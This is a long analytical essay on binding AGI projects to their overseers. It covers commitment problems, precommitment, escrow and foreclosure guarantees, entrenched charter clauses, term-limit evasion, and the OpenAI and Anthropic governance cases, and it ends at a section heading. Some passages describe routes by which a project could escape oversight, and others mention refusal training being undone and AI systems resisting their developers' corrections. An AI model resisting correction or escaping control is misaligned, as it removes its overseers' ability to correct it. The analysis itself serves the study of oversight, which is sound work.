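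The captains protect each other, and the ruler can often cheat people they regard as outsiders without losing the captains' trust. But Myerson suggests that if the ruler has always presented himself to his supporters as someone who obeys the constitution, they may take a breach of it as a sign that he would cheat them too. So a constitution is in danger when the holder of the most powerful office is confident that his supporters would still trust him after he openly violated it. If this is right, an AGI company's charter depends partly on whether its engineers and investors joined because of what the charter promised. Employees who came mainly for the shares may not see an attack on the safety committee as an attack on themselves.

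### Bargains that a stronger party cannot promise to keep

A project and a government might settle the matter by bargaining, since a fight could destroy a great deal that both would prefer to divide. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements, they will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the legal rights. Under a political version of the Coase theorem, societies would choose efficient policies regardless of who holds power, because those who would lose from a bad policy could pay the powerful to drop it.

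Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that mutually beneficial political deals fail because nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. Suppose citizens offer a dictator a generous pension if he steps down. If he steps down first, they no longer have a reason to pay him. If they pay first, he can keep both the money and the job. So the deal does not happen, even though it might leave everyone better off. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas reported a laboratory experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even where using these meant redistributing political power.

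A capability gap makes the problem worse if it is about to grow. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers two sides that divide a stream of benefits round after round. Either can start a fight in which the winner takes the whole stream for good, but fighting destroys a fraction *d* of it. Both sides know that one of them is rising, and that its chance of winning a fight will increase by *Δ* in the next round. Powell shows that, if they are patient enough, the declining side attacks at once when

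*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the declining party would lose by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what the fight would destroy.

Suppose a government would have a 90% chance of defeating an AGI project today, but only a 10% chance after the project's next training run, and a fight would destroy 20% of all future benefits. If the government acts now, it can expect 72% of those benefits (0.9 × 0.8). If it waits, the project could expect 72% from fighting and will never accept less, which leaves the government at most 28%. The project can offer everything it has this year, but it cannot credibly promise more than 28% in later years, so a patient government will shut it down now.

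The project loses by this too because, like Myerson's autocrat, it is free to break its word. It can expect only 8% from a fight today, so it would willingly promise the government 80% for ever and keep 20%. Both would be better off, but the government knows that the project would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about states: both sides would like the rising state to guarantee its good behaviour, but both know that the guarantee would be worthless once that state dominates.

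In this example the shift is 80 percentage points, but anything above 25 would have been enough. Powell also discusses a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to their military power. If each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, the states never fight, because the rising state always asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving way. Powell finds that they may fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. If fighting destroys 20% of the benefits, the jump has to be about 25 points to make war certain.

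This result gives reason to doubt that governments will step in before it is too late. Even a far-sighted, well-informed government might tolerate a long series of small advances that it would have fought to prevent if they had come all at once. The states in Fearon's model understand exactly what is happening, but at each step they would lose more by fighting than by conceding a little.

It is uncertain how often real shifts in power are large enough to cause a fight. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, acknowledges that his condition seems to require a very large shift, which may look implausible. Governments that see themselves falling behind can usually limit the shift by spending more on weapons. An AGI project might be an exception if its rivals cannot buy comparable systems in time. But if they are only a few months behind, Powell's doubt applies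 to AGI as well. He also notes that outside aid or access to capital markets can ease the problem by letting the rising side hand over more before it becomes strong.

### What the models leave out

Powell assumes that both sides know how strong they are and what each of them wants. A real project leader would have to guess. Take the threshold of 10% again, and suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that a challenge has no chance of succeeding and that it has a 30% chance. On average he expects 15%, so he keeps the limit, even though he may already be strong enough to ignore it safely. Uncertainty about a capability gap can therefore keep a check in place after the threat that enforced it has gone. It can also lead him into a fight he will lose, if he puts too much trust in systems he has never used against a serious opponent.

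Secrecy also changes the analysis of shifting power. In work introduced by Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, they can deter it by threatening to attack. If they can't, a state may try to finish before they find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone. By this reasoning, a project that lets outsiders monitor its training runs gives up some freedom but is safer from a government that might otherwise act on suspicion.

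Most of these models also treat the leadership as one person. Dividing power among several directors might help, since they could restrain each other, but the division may not last. In Myerson's model of an oligarchy, members share the revenue equally, so a new member costs the others more than a captain on a wage would, and they prefer to keep the group small. In his numerical example, if challengers come less often than once in 20 years, the oligarchs always want their group to be smaller than a rival's. The directors of a dominant project might likewise find they could do without some of their colleagues. Powell adds that factions within a state may go to war because they cannot commit to a division of the gains among themselves, even where a united leadership would have kept the peace.

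Finally, people care about things other than income and power. If a leader thinks it wrong to override the board, *G* may be zero or negative, and he will then keep the limit even if nobody could punish him. A leader who fears a reckless rival may see an enormous gain in overriding it. If *G* is 10,000 and *L* is still 90, the threshold is about 99%, so he will go ahead unless he is almost certain to fail. The captains' motives matter just as much. Some engineers would work without pay for a leader they believed in, and others would refuse to help him seize power whatever he offered.

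## Commitments made before the advantage exists

A project that is about to become more powerful than its government may want to offer the government a generous settlement, but the government has no reason to accept a promise that the project could later break. Both would gain if the project could bind itself to the promise while it is still weak. Social scientists call this *precommitment*, which means limiting one's own future choices, either by removing options or by making them less attractive. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight.

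In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave an example that uses a cost instead. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house wants to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Buying at $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all, so the seller can see that he will refuse that price. Patell and Guest cite Schelling's general point, which he called a paradox, that people can sometimes constrain an opponent only if they can bind themselves.

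A project can commit itself in advance by removing an option or by agreeing to a forfeit if it breaks its word. Removing an option needs no enforcer, but a forfeit works only if someone can make the project pay. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay, just as it could refuse to obey a court. Removing an option is therefore safer for everyone else, unless the project can restore it.

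### Ulysses and his crew

The political theorist Jon Elster took his main example of precommitment from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster explains that people bind themselves because they expect passion or a change of preferences to lead them astray. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

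Many writers have compared constitutions to the ropes that bound Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes an early example from Spinoza, who thought that kings act like Ulysses when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Judges who later refuse an unlawful command are obeying the king's original instruction, as the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him.

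The comparison relies heavily on the crew. Levinson asks what would serve as the ropes for a political community, and Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses' men had an easy decision because he had warned them exactly how he would change his mind. The staff of an AGI project might have a much harder one. If the leader promised to obey the safety committee and now says that a reckless rival is a month behind, they have to decide whether he has given in to temptation or learned something important.

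Elster himself came to doubt the comparison. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) calls this claim too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding.

Elster's *Ulises revisitado* describes how Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles in July 1789, while the constituent assembly was meeting there. The constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. Louis had no part in making this rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself. Elster does accept some cases as real self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

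A project's commitments may also be limits that some people place on others. For instance, current directors may want to bind a future chief executive, or a government may require a promise before it grants a licence. Such limits can still have value, because overseers have most of their bargaining power before the project gains its advantage and may then impose stricter rules than the project would choose for itself.

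Elster's other doubt, which is more serious for this purpose, is that a constitution usually only makes change difficult, whereas the ropes made it impossible for Ulysses to reach the Sirens. Even a clause that forbids its own amendment leaves people free to act outside the constitution. An heir who fears that he will waste his inheritance can bind himself by buying a certificate that the bank will not cash for a year, because he does not control the bank. But Elster points out that nothing is external to a society except international bodies with power over it, such as the International Monetary Fund.

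An AGI project today is more like the heir, because banks, courts and foreign governments could each hold it to a promise. If it gains a decisive advantage, it becomes like Elster's society, because nobody outside it can enforce its promises.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to build very powerful AI first. Rivals who feared for their survival might start a war to stop it from doing so. The United States would therefore benefit from showing that it would exercise *restraint* and not destroy other states even if it easily could.

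The model has three stages. A state first sends a costly signal of restraint. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the state gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. The rival does not know whether it faces a restrained state, which gains nothing from dominance, or an aggressive one, which gains a great deal.

The same model can describe a company and a government that could still shut it down. The shutdown replaces the war, and the company's promise to keep obeying its overseers replaces the promise to respect other states. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of costly signals, which the examples below apply to a company.

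| Signal | When the project pays | Does keeping the promise save money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public pledge that staff and customers would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | An expensive safety laboratory |
| Installment cost | Later, in one or more payments | No | A yearly budget for outside inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Yes | Computer chips deposited abroad |

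Sunk costs are poor evidence of sincerity. Although few people spend money on a promise they do not mean, an aggressive project has even more reason to pay than a less aggressive one.

Suppose a shutdown would cost either kind of project 20, and an aggressive project would gain 50 from dominance. A restrained project will pay up to 20 to avoid the shutdown. An aggressive one will pay up to 70, because it would avoid the loss of 20 and keep its chance of gaining 50. The government therefore can't use a payment of 15 to tell the two apart, because both would make it. A payment of 75 would deter the aggressive project, but it would also deter the restrained one, which won't pay more than 20.

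The same reasoning applies to installment costs. An aggressive project can fund the inspectors every year until it no longer needs their approval. Once it has the advantage, it can stop paying, so a promise of future installments may be worth even less than money already spent.

A large safety research budget may do a lot of good, but it is also weak evidence that a company would accept an order to stop. Patell and Guest note that both developers and governments want AI models to follow their instructions, so they would spend money on making them do so anyway.

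Tying hands instead attaches a penalty to breaking the promise. If the penalty is 60, even a project that would gain 50 by breaking the promise will keep it. Both kinds of project make the promise and keep it, so the government still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it does not need to know as long as the penalty is real.

In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty can also expose the aggressive state, but only in an unusual case. The state must be so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty must be high enough (at least 70 with these numbers). The state will then refuse to make the promise, and its rival will know that it is aggressive.

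### Who would punish a broken promise

Most of the penalties that hold a government to its commitments are *audience costs*, the damage to its reputation when it breaks its word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments punish broken promises by withholding future cooperation, which a dominant state might no longer want.

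They think a country would lose something by breaking its promise, because it might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling the world as a tyrant. But they think this loss is probably too small to make a promise credible on its own.

If a company breaks a promise, its engineers can leave and its customers can buy elsewhere, so it may suffer for the breach sooner than a president would. However, its investors could profit from the breach, and a project whose AI systems did all its work could manage without the engineers.

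The wording of a promise can also weaken the penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could take a larger part in decisions to use force, which would increase the penalty a president would face for defying it. But they note that a bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Similarly, a company's promise to consult its board before "releasing a product" might not cover a system that it used only internally.

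### Changes in power and in people

A penalty that deters a state now may not deter it once it has the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem* and distinguish it from the *type shift problem*, the risk that the state itself turns aggressive.

They give a simple condition for the type shift problem. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive after making its promise. The rival loses *c* if it fights now and *V*<sub>B</sub> if the state later turns on it. It holds back only if

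*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>.

If the rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being dominated, it will tolerate up to a 20% chance that the state changes. If the chance is higher, it attacks even if it is sure that the present leaders are sincere.

This condition assumes that the penalty is too small to stop the state from breaking its promise if it turned aggressive. A penalty large enough to deter even the most aggressive leader would make changes of leadership matter much less. An AGI project's overseers should therefore set the penalty by considering the worst person who might plausibly become chief executive, rather than how much they trust the current one.

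A government also usually loses much less by closing a company than by fighting a war. If it would lose 5 by closing the project, instead of 20, it should tolerate only a 5% chance of losing 100. But it would also give up the project's medicines and economic growth, which might be worth far more than 5.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and would attack at anything above 20%. Modest measures that together lowered its estimate to 15% would prevent the attack, even though none of them would bind a determined aggressor. These measures might include holding regular diplomatic talks, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and publishing rules for military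 AI.

This hopeful result applies poorly to a project and its overseers. Patell and Guest want to prevent a war, so a reassuring signal works if the rival believes it. A safety committee also needs the signal to be true. If false reassurance persuades the committee not to act, it may lose its last chance to stop the project.

### A deposit held by someone else

Patell and Guest regard reducible costs as among the more promising of the four kinds of signal. Their main example is *escrow*, in which an independent third party holds assets for people who have made an agreement. A project could deposit something valuable and lose it if it broke its promise. Unlike a loss of reputation, this loss would not depend on anyone's disapproval.

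In the table's illustrative case, a project deposits assets worth 100 and promises to obey its safety committee. It keeps the promise if its expected loss from defiance is at least as large as its gain. The expected loss is the value of the deposit multiplied by the chance that the holder can keep the deposit from the project.

| Situation | Deposit | Gain from defiance | Chance that the holder can keep the deposit | Expected loss | Does the project obey? |
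|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it makes the promise | 100 | 60 | 100% | 100 | Yes |
| Dominance comes within reach | 100 | 400 | 100% | 100 | No |
| It has added to the deposit | 500 | 400 | 100% | 500 | Yes |
| It may be able to seize the deposit | 500 | 400 | 50% | 250 | No |

In the second row the deposit has become too small. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. It seems very unlikely that anyone would give up world domination to recover an artefact. Regular additions seem better, but the project must make them before it is powerful enough to refuse. An agreement might require it to place half the chips for every new data centre in escrow before switching the others on.

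The last row is a harder problem because a larger deposit helps only if its holder can keep it. With a deposit of 500 and a gain of 400, the holder needs at least an 80% chance of keeping the deposit. A bank or court in the host state might lose the ability to do so quite early. A foreign government with its own army could probably keep the deposit for longer, especially if it had nuclear weapons, but by definition even that government could not resist a project with a decisive advantage.

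Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach. The project would then have to defeat its overseers and the holder at the same time, which is harder than defeating either alone. This helps while the project's advantage is partial, but the holder has to notice the breach in time, and a project that could disable the holder's communications might prevent that.

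The parties also have to decide when the project gets its deposit back. If the agreement sets a date, an aggressive project can behave well until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest's most interesting answer is for the project to deposit computer chips indefinitely in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The project could go on training and running AI systems, and the country could seize or destroy the chips if the project broke its promise.

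This arrangement could make a project dependent on outsiders when it would otherwise be escaping their control. It would stop working once the project had enough chips elsewhere. The project would also have to trust the holder of the chips, which might be tempted to keep such valuable hardware even if the project had behaved perfectly.

Patell and Guest also consider *automatic degradation*, which needs no holder. A mechanism would lock or destroy important assets when it detected a breach, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. The mechanism would need to be very hard to fool, since a rival who could forge evidence of a breach could cripple an innocent project.

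One precedent for such commitments is the "snapback" rule in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. A participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions. The legal penalty was automatic, but governments still had to decide whether to enforce it.

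### Removing the ability to act

Patell and Guest call a step a *foreclosure guarantee* if it would make it impossible, or nearly impossible, for a state to use its advantage against others. For example, a developer might build AI systems that lacked dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new weapons, or systems that had these capabilities but refused to use them, even if their operator ordered them to.

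The second kind would be particularly valuable inside an AGI project. If the project's systems refused to help anyone defy the safety committee, the leader could not use them to replace staff who refused. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users have often found ways around the intended refusals.

Even a guarantee that worked would be hard to verify. Overseers would need to know that the systems they had inspected were safe and that nobody had altered them since. They would also need to know that the project had no other powerful systems hidden, which might require them to track large numbers of chips. A company might resist such inspections to protect its trade secrets, so its refusal would not prove that it was hiding anything else.

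A guarantee about AI systems might also not cover what people do with the results. A system that refused to design weapons could still discover new materials or manufacturing methods that engineers could use to build weapons without its help. A ban broad enough to prevent this might also stop the system from doing useful medical research.

Active shields, an idea that Patell and Guest take from Eric Drexler, would instead build the limit into the weapons, which could fire only in response to an attack. Their owner would then have a reason to fake an attack so that they would fire, and its enemies would have a reason to hide a real one from the weapons' detection systems. A weapon that shuts down outside a certain area is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Either kind would reassure others only if the owner had few ordinary weapons and could not secretly build more.

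The hardest problem is succession. AI systems already help build their successors, so a project could obey every limit on its current system and use it to design a new one without those limits. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help build another only if the new one had the same guarantee. The rule would have to hold for many generations of systems, although developers cannot reliably control the behaviour of even one. It could also make the systems resist their developers' attempts to correct their own mistakes.

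*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could let an institution last for millions of years or more by solving the problem of succession. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and later generations reinterpret the rules, whereas AI systems could preserve exact copies of the founders' instructions and check later systems against them. This is plausible if the institution already controls the AI systems and nobody can overpower it, but overseers need to bind a project before that point. Whoever can retrain the systems can change what they enforce, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that developers commonly use to make it refuse requests. To bind itself, the project would have to give up control of the weights permanently, and it might then be unable to correct a bad instruction. *Multi-Agent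 Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of interactions between advanced AI systems.

Restraining one person inside a project is easier than restraining the whole project. Patell and Guest mention permissive action links, the locks that prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. These locks can stop an individual officer but not the military that owns them. An AGI project could likewise require several people to approve any change to its systems' instructions. The project could remove this requirement at any time, but its leader could not do so alone as long as the others refused and he had no other way to reach the weights.

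## Entrenched clauses in a founding charter

The founders of an AGI project could require in its charter that several people approve any change to its AI systems' instructions. They would then have to stop those people, or their successors, from deleting the rule. The usual method is *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or forbidding changes to it.

A body with unlimited legal power may be unable to entrench anything against itself. In Law's account, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to resolve this puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of omnipotence. A parliament with *continuing* omnipotence can make any law at any time, so it can never bind its successors. A parliament with *self-embracing* omnipotence can bind them, but only by giving up some of its power for good. British courts treat Parliament's power as continuing, though they may let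 it set stricter procedures for itself. Law wrote in 2005 that if Parliament required an unmistakably clear statement before the country could leave the European Union, the courts would enforce that requirement. He had little doubt that they would also accept a law that took the country out.

A government project may be harder to bind than a company, because a company gets its legal powers from a state whose courts can hold it to its charter. Law points out that constitutions give governments some powers they cannot sign away, and that American governments can use these powers and their legal immunities to avoid having courts enforce their commitments. The charter of a national AGI project might therefore be legally weaker than a company's even before any capability gap opened.

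### Five devices, and who has to act

| Device | How it works | Who must act if the project breaks the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A change needs more than half the votes, for instance seven of nine directors | The outvoted directors, who must go to court |
| Unamendable clause | No vote can change the rule | A court, which must declare the change void, and the officials who carry out its judgments |
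| Outside consent | A body the project does not control must agree | That body, which must notice the change and sue |
| Delay between votes | The same change must pass twice, some time apart | Members or voters, who must use the interval to organise |
| Sunset and forced renewal | A power lapses on a fixed date unless someone renews it | Staff and suppliers, who must stop serving the project when the date passes |

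A supermajority rule protects a clause only if the voters decide independently. Suppose each of nine directors independently has a 60% chance of voting to abolish the safety committee. The proposal passes 73% of the time under simple majority rule, but only 23% if it needs seven votes. If all nine instead copy the chief executive, who has a 60% chance of wanting the change, it passes 60% of the time under either rule. Whoever appoints the directors may therefore matter more than the threshold. The drafters also have to entrench the amendment rule itself. Otherwise five directors can vote to lower the threshold from seven to five, and then abolish the committee.

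Germany's constitution of 1949 has the best-known unamendable clause. It forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the country's division into states, and the Constitutional Court can strike down one that does. Sweden uses delay instead. Its parliament must adopt a change to the fundamental laws twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove the people who proposed it. Delay helps against a panic or a temporary majority, but it would do little against a project leader who expected a decisive advantage within the year, since he could skip the second vote and ignore the clause.

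Under a sunset clause, a power expires unless it is renewed, so opponents do not need to win a vote to stop the ruler. From 1689, the English Parliament gave the Crown the power to discipline its peacetime army by court martial for only about a year at a time. A king who stopped calling Parliament would soon have lost his legal authority to discipline his soldiers. A charter could similarly make a project's permission to train larger models expire after a year unless the safety committee renewed it. But the computers would keep running after the permission expired, so somebody would have to switch them off.

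### How presidents get round term limits

Presidential term limits are a good test of entrenchment because they are usually clear, they apply on a known date, and the person they constrain commands the army. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at every case since 2000 in which a president reached his term limit, excluding a few very small or unusual countries. They found 234 cases in 106 countries and wrote a memo on each country from news reports and earlier research.

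About a third of these presidents tried to stay in office, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. Those who tried looked for a legal way around the constitution, and two-thirds of the attempts involved an amendment. None of them ignored the constitution outright, although an earlier study found nine leaders who did so before 2000. The table gives the results for each route, with an illustrative counterpart in an AGI project.

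| Route | Result | Counterpart in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40% failed | The board votes to delete the clause |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | None failed | The project moves its staff and systems to a new company with a new charter |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | One failed | The company's lawyers advise that internal use is not a "release" |
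| Rule through a chosen successor | Two-thirds failed | The chief executive resigns in favour of a loyal deputy |
| Delay the election | About a third failed | The board postpones a safety review because of an emergency |

About a third of the attempts failed, the vast majority of them because of widespread popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had stopped a president, the Colombian Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term in 2010. Niger's court also ruled against its president, Mamadou Tandja, in 2009, but he dissolved the court and held his referendum anyway. In 30% of the cases where the president stayed in office, a court had helped him.

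These figures probably understate what courts and term limits achieve, because a president deterred by a court is counted as one who did not try. Two-thirds of the presidents left without a serious attempt to stay, and some may have left because they expected to lose. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted another term but had known it would never work.

Versteeg and colleagues suggest that amendments meet more resistance because they are highly visible and give the opposition something to organise around, which fits Weingast's account of constitutions as focal points. Part of the difference may instead arise because presidents are likely to ask a court for help only if they already control it. Still, the drafters of a project's charter should consider the less visible routes. They could require the same supermajority to transfer staff, chips or model weights to another company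 as to amend the charter. A leader who wanted to escape the safety committee would then have to win a public vote.

It is harder to draw conclusions about a project with a decisive advantage. The presidents in the study took care to follow legal forms because they still needed officials, soldiers and foreign lenders to accept them. A leader who needed nobody's acceptance could act as Tandja did.

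In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave for one term than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. During their absence, other political forces have time to grow. A charter might apply this idea by suspending a chief executive's authority over training for a year instead of dismissing her. But she would have little reason to wait if she thought someone would build AGI during that year.

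### Which clauses last, and which make a difference

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates the life expectancy of national constitutions written since 1789 at about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped write them and if they were detailed and fairly easy to amend.

The last finding counts against trying to protect a charter by making it rigid. People who cannot amend a constitution that no longer suits them may replace it, and the presidents who sought another term by doing so all succeeded. The study is observational, so its results may partly reflect that flexible constitutions are less risky for peaceful countries. But an AGI project's circumstances will change much faster than a country's usually do. Its founders might do best to entrench a few clauses, such as the safety committee's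 power to halt a release, and to leave the technical rules easy to update.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) compared the political rights written in constitutions with actual practice in 186 countries. They found that governments respected organisational rights, such as the rights to form parties and unions, better where the constitution contained them. They found no such pattern for individual rights such as free speech. Their explanation is that a union has members, money and lawyers to defend its own right to exist, whereas a citizen silenced by the government is often alone.

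Countries with strong unions may be more likely both to write down union rights and to respect them, so the written right may not be why they are respected. It is still plausible that writing the rights down helps, and this agrees with the laboratory finding that resistance is fragile when a leader can single people out. A project's charter might protect its engineers better by giving a staff association the right to meet privately and read safety reports than by promising not to punish anyone who speaks up.

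Levinson adds another reason why people keep written limits they would not choose today: they build careers, organisations and plans around existing rules, so they have more to lose from a change as time goes on. American politicians have had more than two centuries to adapt to the Senate, while the staff and investors of AI companies have had a few years to adapt to their charters, and the companies have changed their structures more than once in that time.

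### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI described its primary duty as being to humanity. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This is more specific than most statements of principle, but the Charter named nobody outside OpenAI to decide when a rival had reached that point, and nobody who could compel OpenAI to act.

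The *capped-profit* structure of 2019 was a stronger commitment. OpenAI created a business under its nonprofit and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The limit was a specific number written into a contract, and the nonprofit's board had both the right and a financial reason to defend it.

In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. In exchange, the nonprofit received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist. The cap could be removed because the nonprofit, which could have insisted on keeping it, agreed to the exchange.

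The attorneys general had more effect. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with their offices. Delaware also required the business's directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. So outside consent worked here, but on a company that could not have restructured in defiance of the two states and that wanted investors to feel sure of their shares.

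Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. He had given the organisation $38 million in its early years, and he accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared plan to run it as a nonprofit. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* that Musk wanted the court to remove both men and award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

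He lost on 18 May because he had sued too late. The nine jurors, who had only an advisory role, took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) explains, the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and never reached the accusations themselves. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke a binding promise. (Its lawyers argued that his donations had come with no strings attached.)

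When the timing of his lawsuit against OpenAI was disputed, Musk testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is not the same as having it stolen, and that he would have sued sooner if he had thought the theft had happened. When an organisation moves away from a vague promise over several years, a critic who sues early may have no breach to point to, and one who waits may miss the deadline. A clause that forbade OpenAI to issue uncapped shares without the donors' consent would have made the date of a breach clear. Even with such a clause, a court might have been too slow. More than two years passed between Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI and the verdict, and a project could gain a decisive advantage in less time.

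### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to let people with no financial interest in the company choose its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested" members who can select and remove part of the board, and eventually a majority. The trustees get these votes from a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the arrangement, explains that it supplements the company's status as a public benefit corporation. That status alone gives outsiders little power, since Delaware lets only stockholders with large enough holdings sue a company for neglecting its public benefit.

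AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A later analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring on one point. It concluded that the Class T stock lasts until the trust decides to convert it, and that the company cannot strip the holder of its powers before then.

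These readings are compatible, because stockholders might leave the share alone and change the rules of the trust that holds it. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an entry that an AI model checked, gives 85% of the voting power as one threshold for amending the trust before the company's stock market listing. Under that rule, stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could have blocked an amendment, but they would also have been among those who stood to gain the most money from weakening the trust.

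Anthropic is changing this structure as it prepares to go public. Under its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, the trust will generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. A new Class F share will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The founders will decide by majority vote how to use that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them could direct it.

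The trust's majority may be less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a seven-member board on which the trust directly elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If so, the trust can be sure of only three votes and needs a fourth to win.

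The trust needs those votes because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, the prospectus gives it no power to dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, will sit on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the board.

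In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters, will go to employees other than the founders, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If Zvi is right, the listing protects the trust well against investors who want more profit but poorly against the founders, who run the company and are the people a safety-minded trust would most need to restrain. Employees would then be an important check, since the founders would need their votes to overrule the trust.

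The founders' share will eventually lapse. Once most of the founders have left, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who bought a majority of the shares would normally need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. Zvi expects this change, which gives the company some protection against a hostile buyer, to come well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates transformative AI.

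### Can a company write its own constitution?

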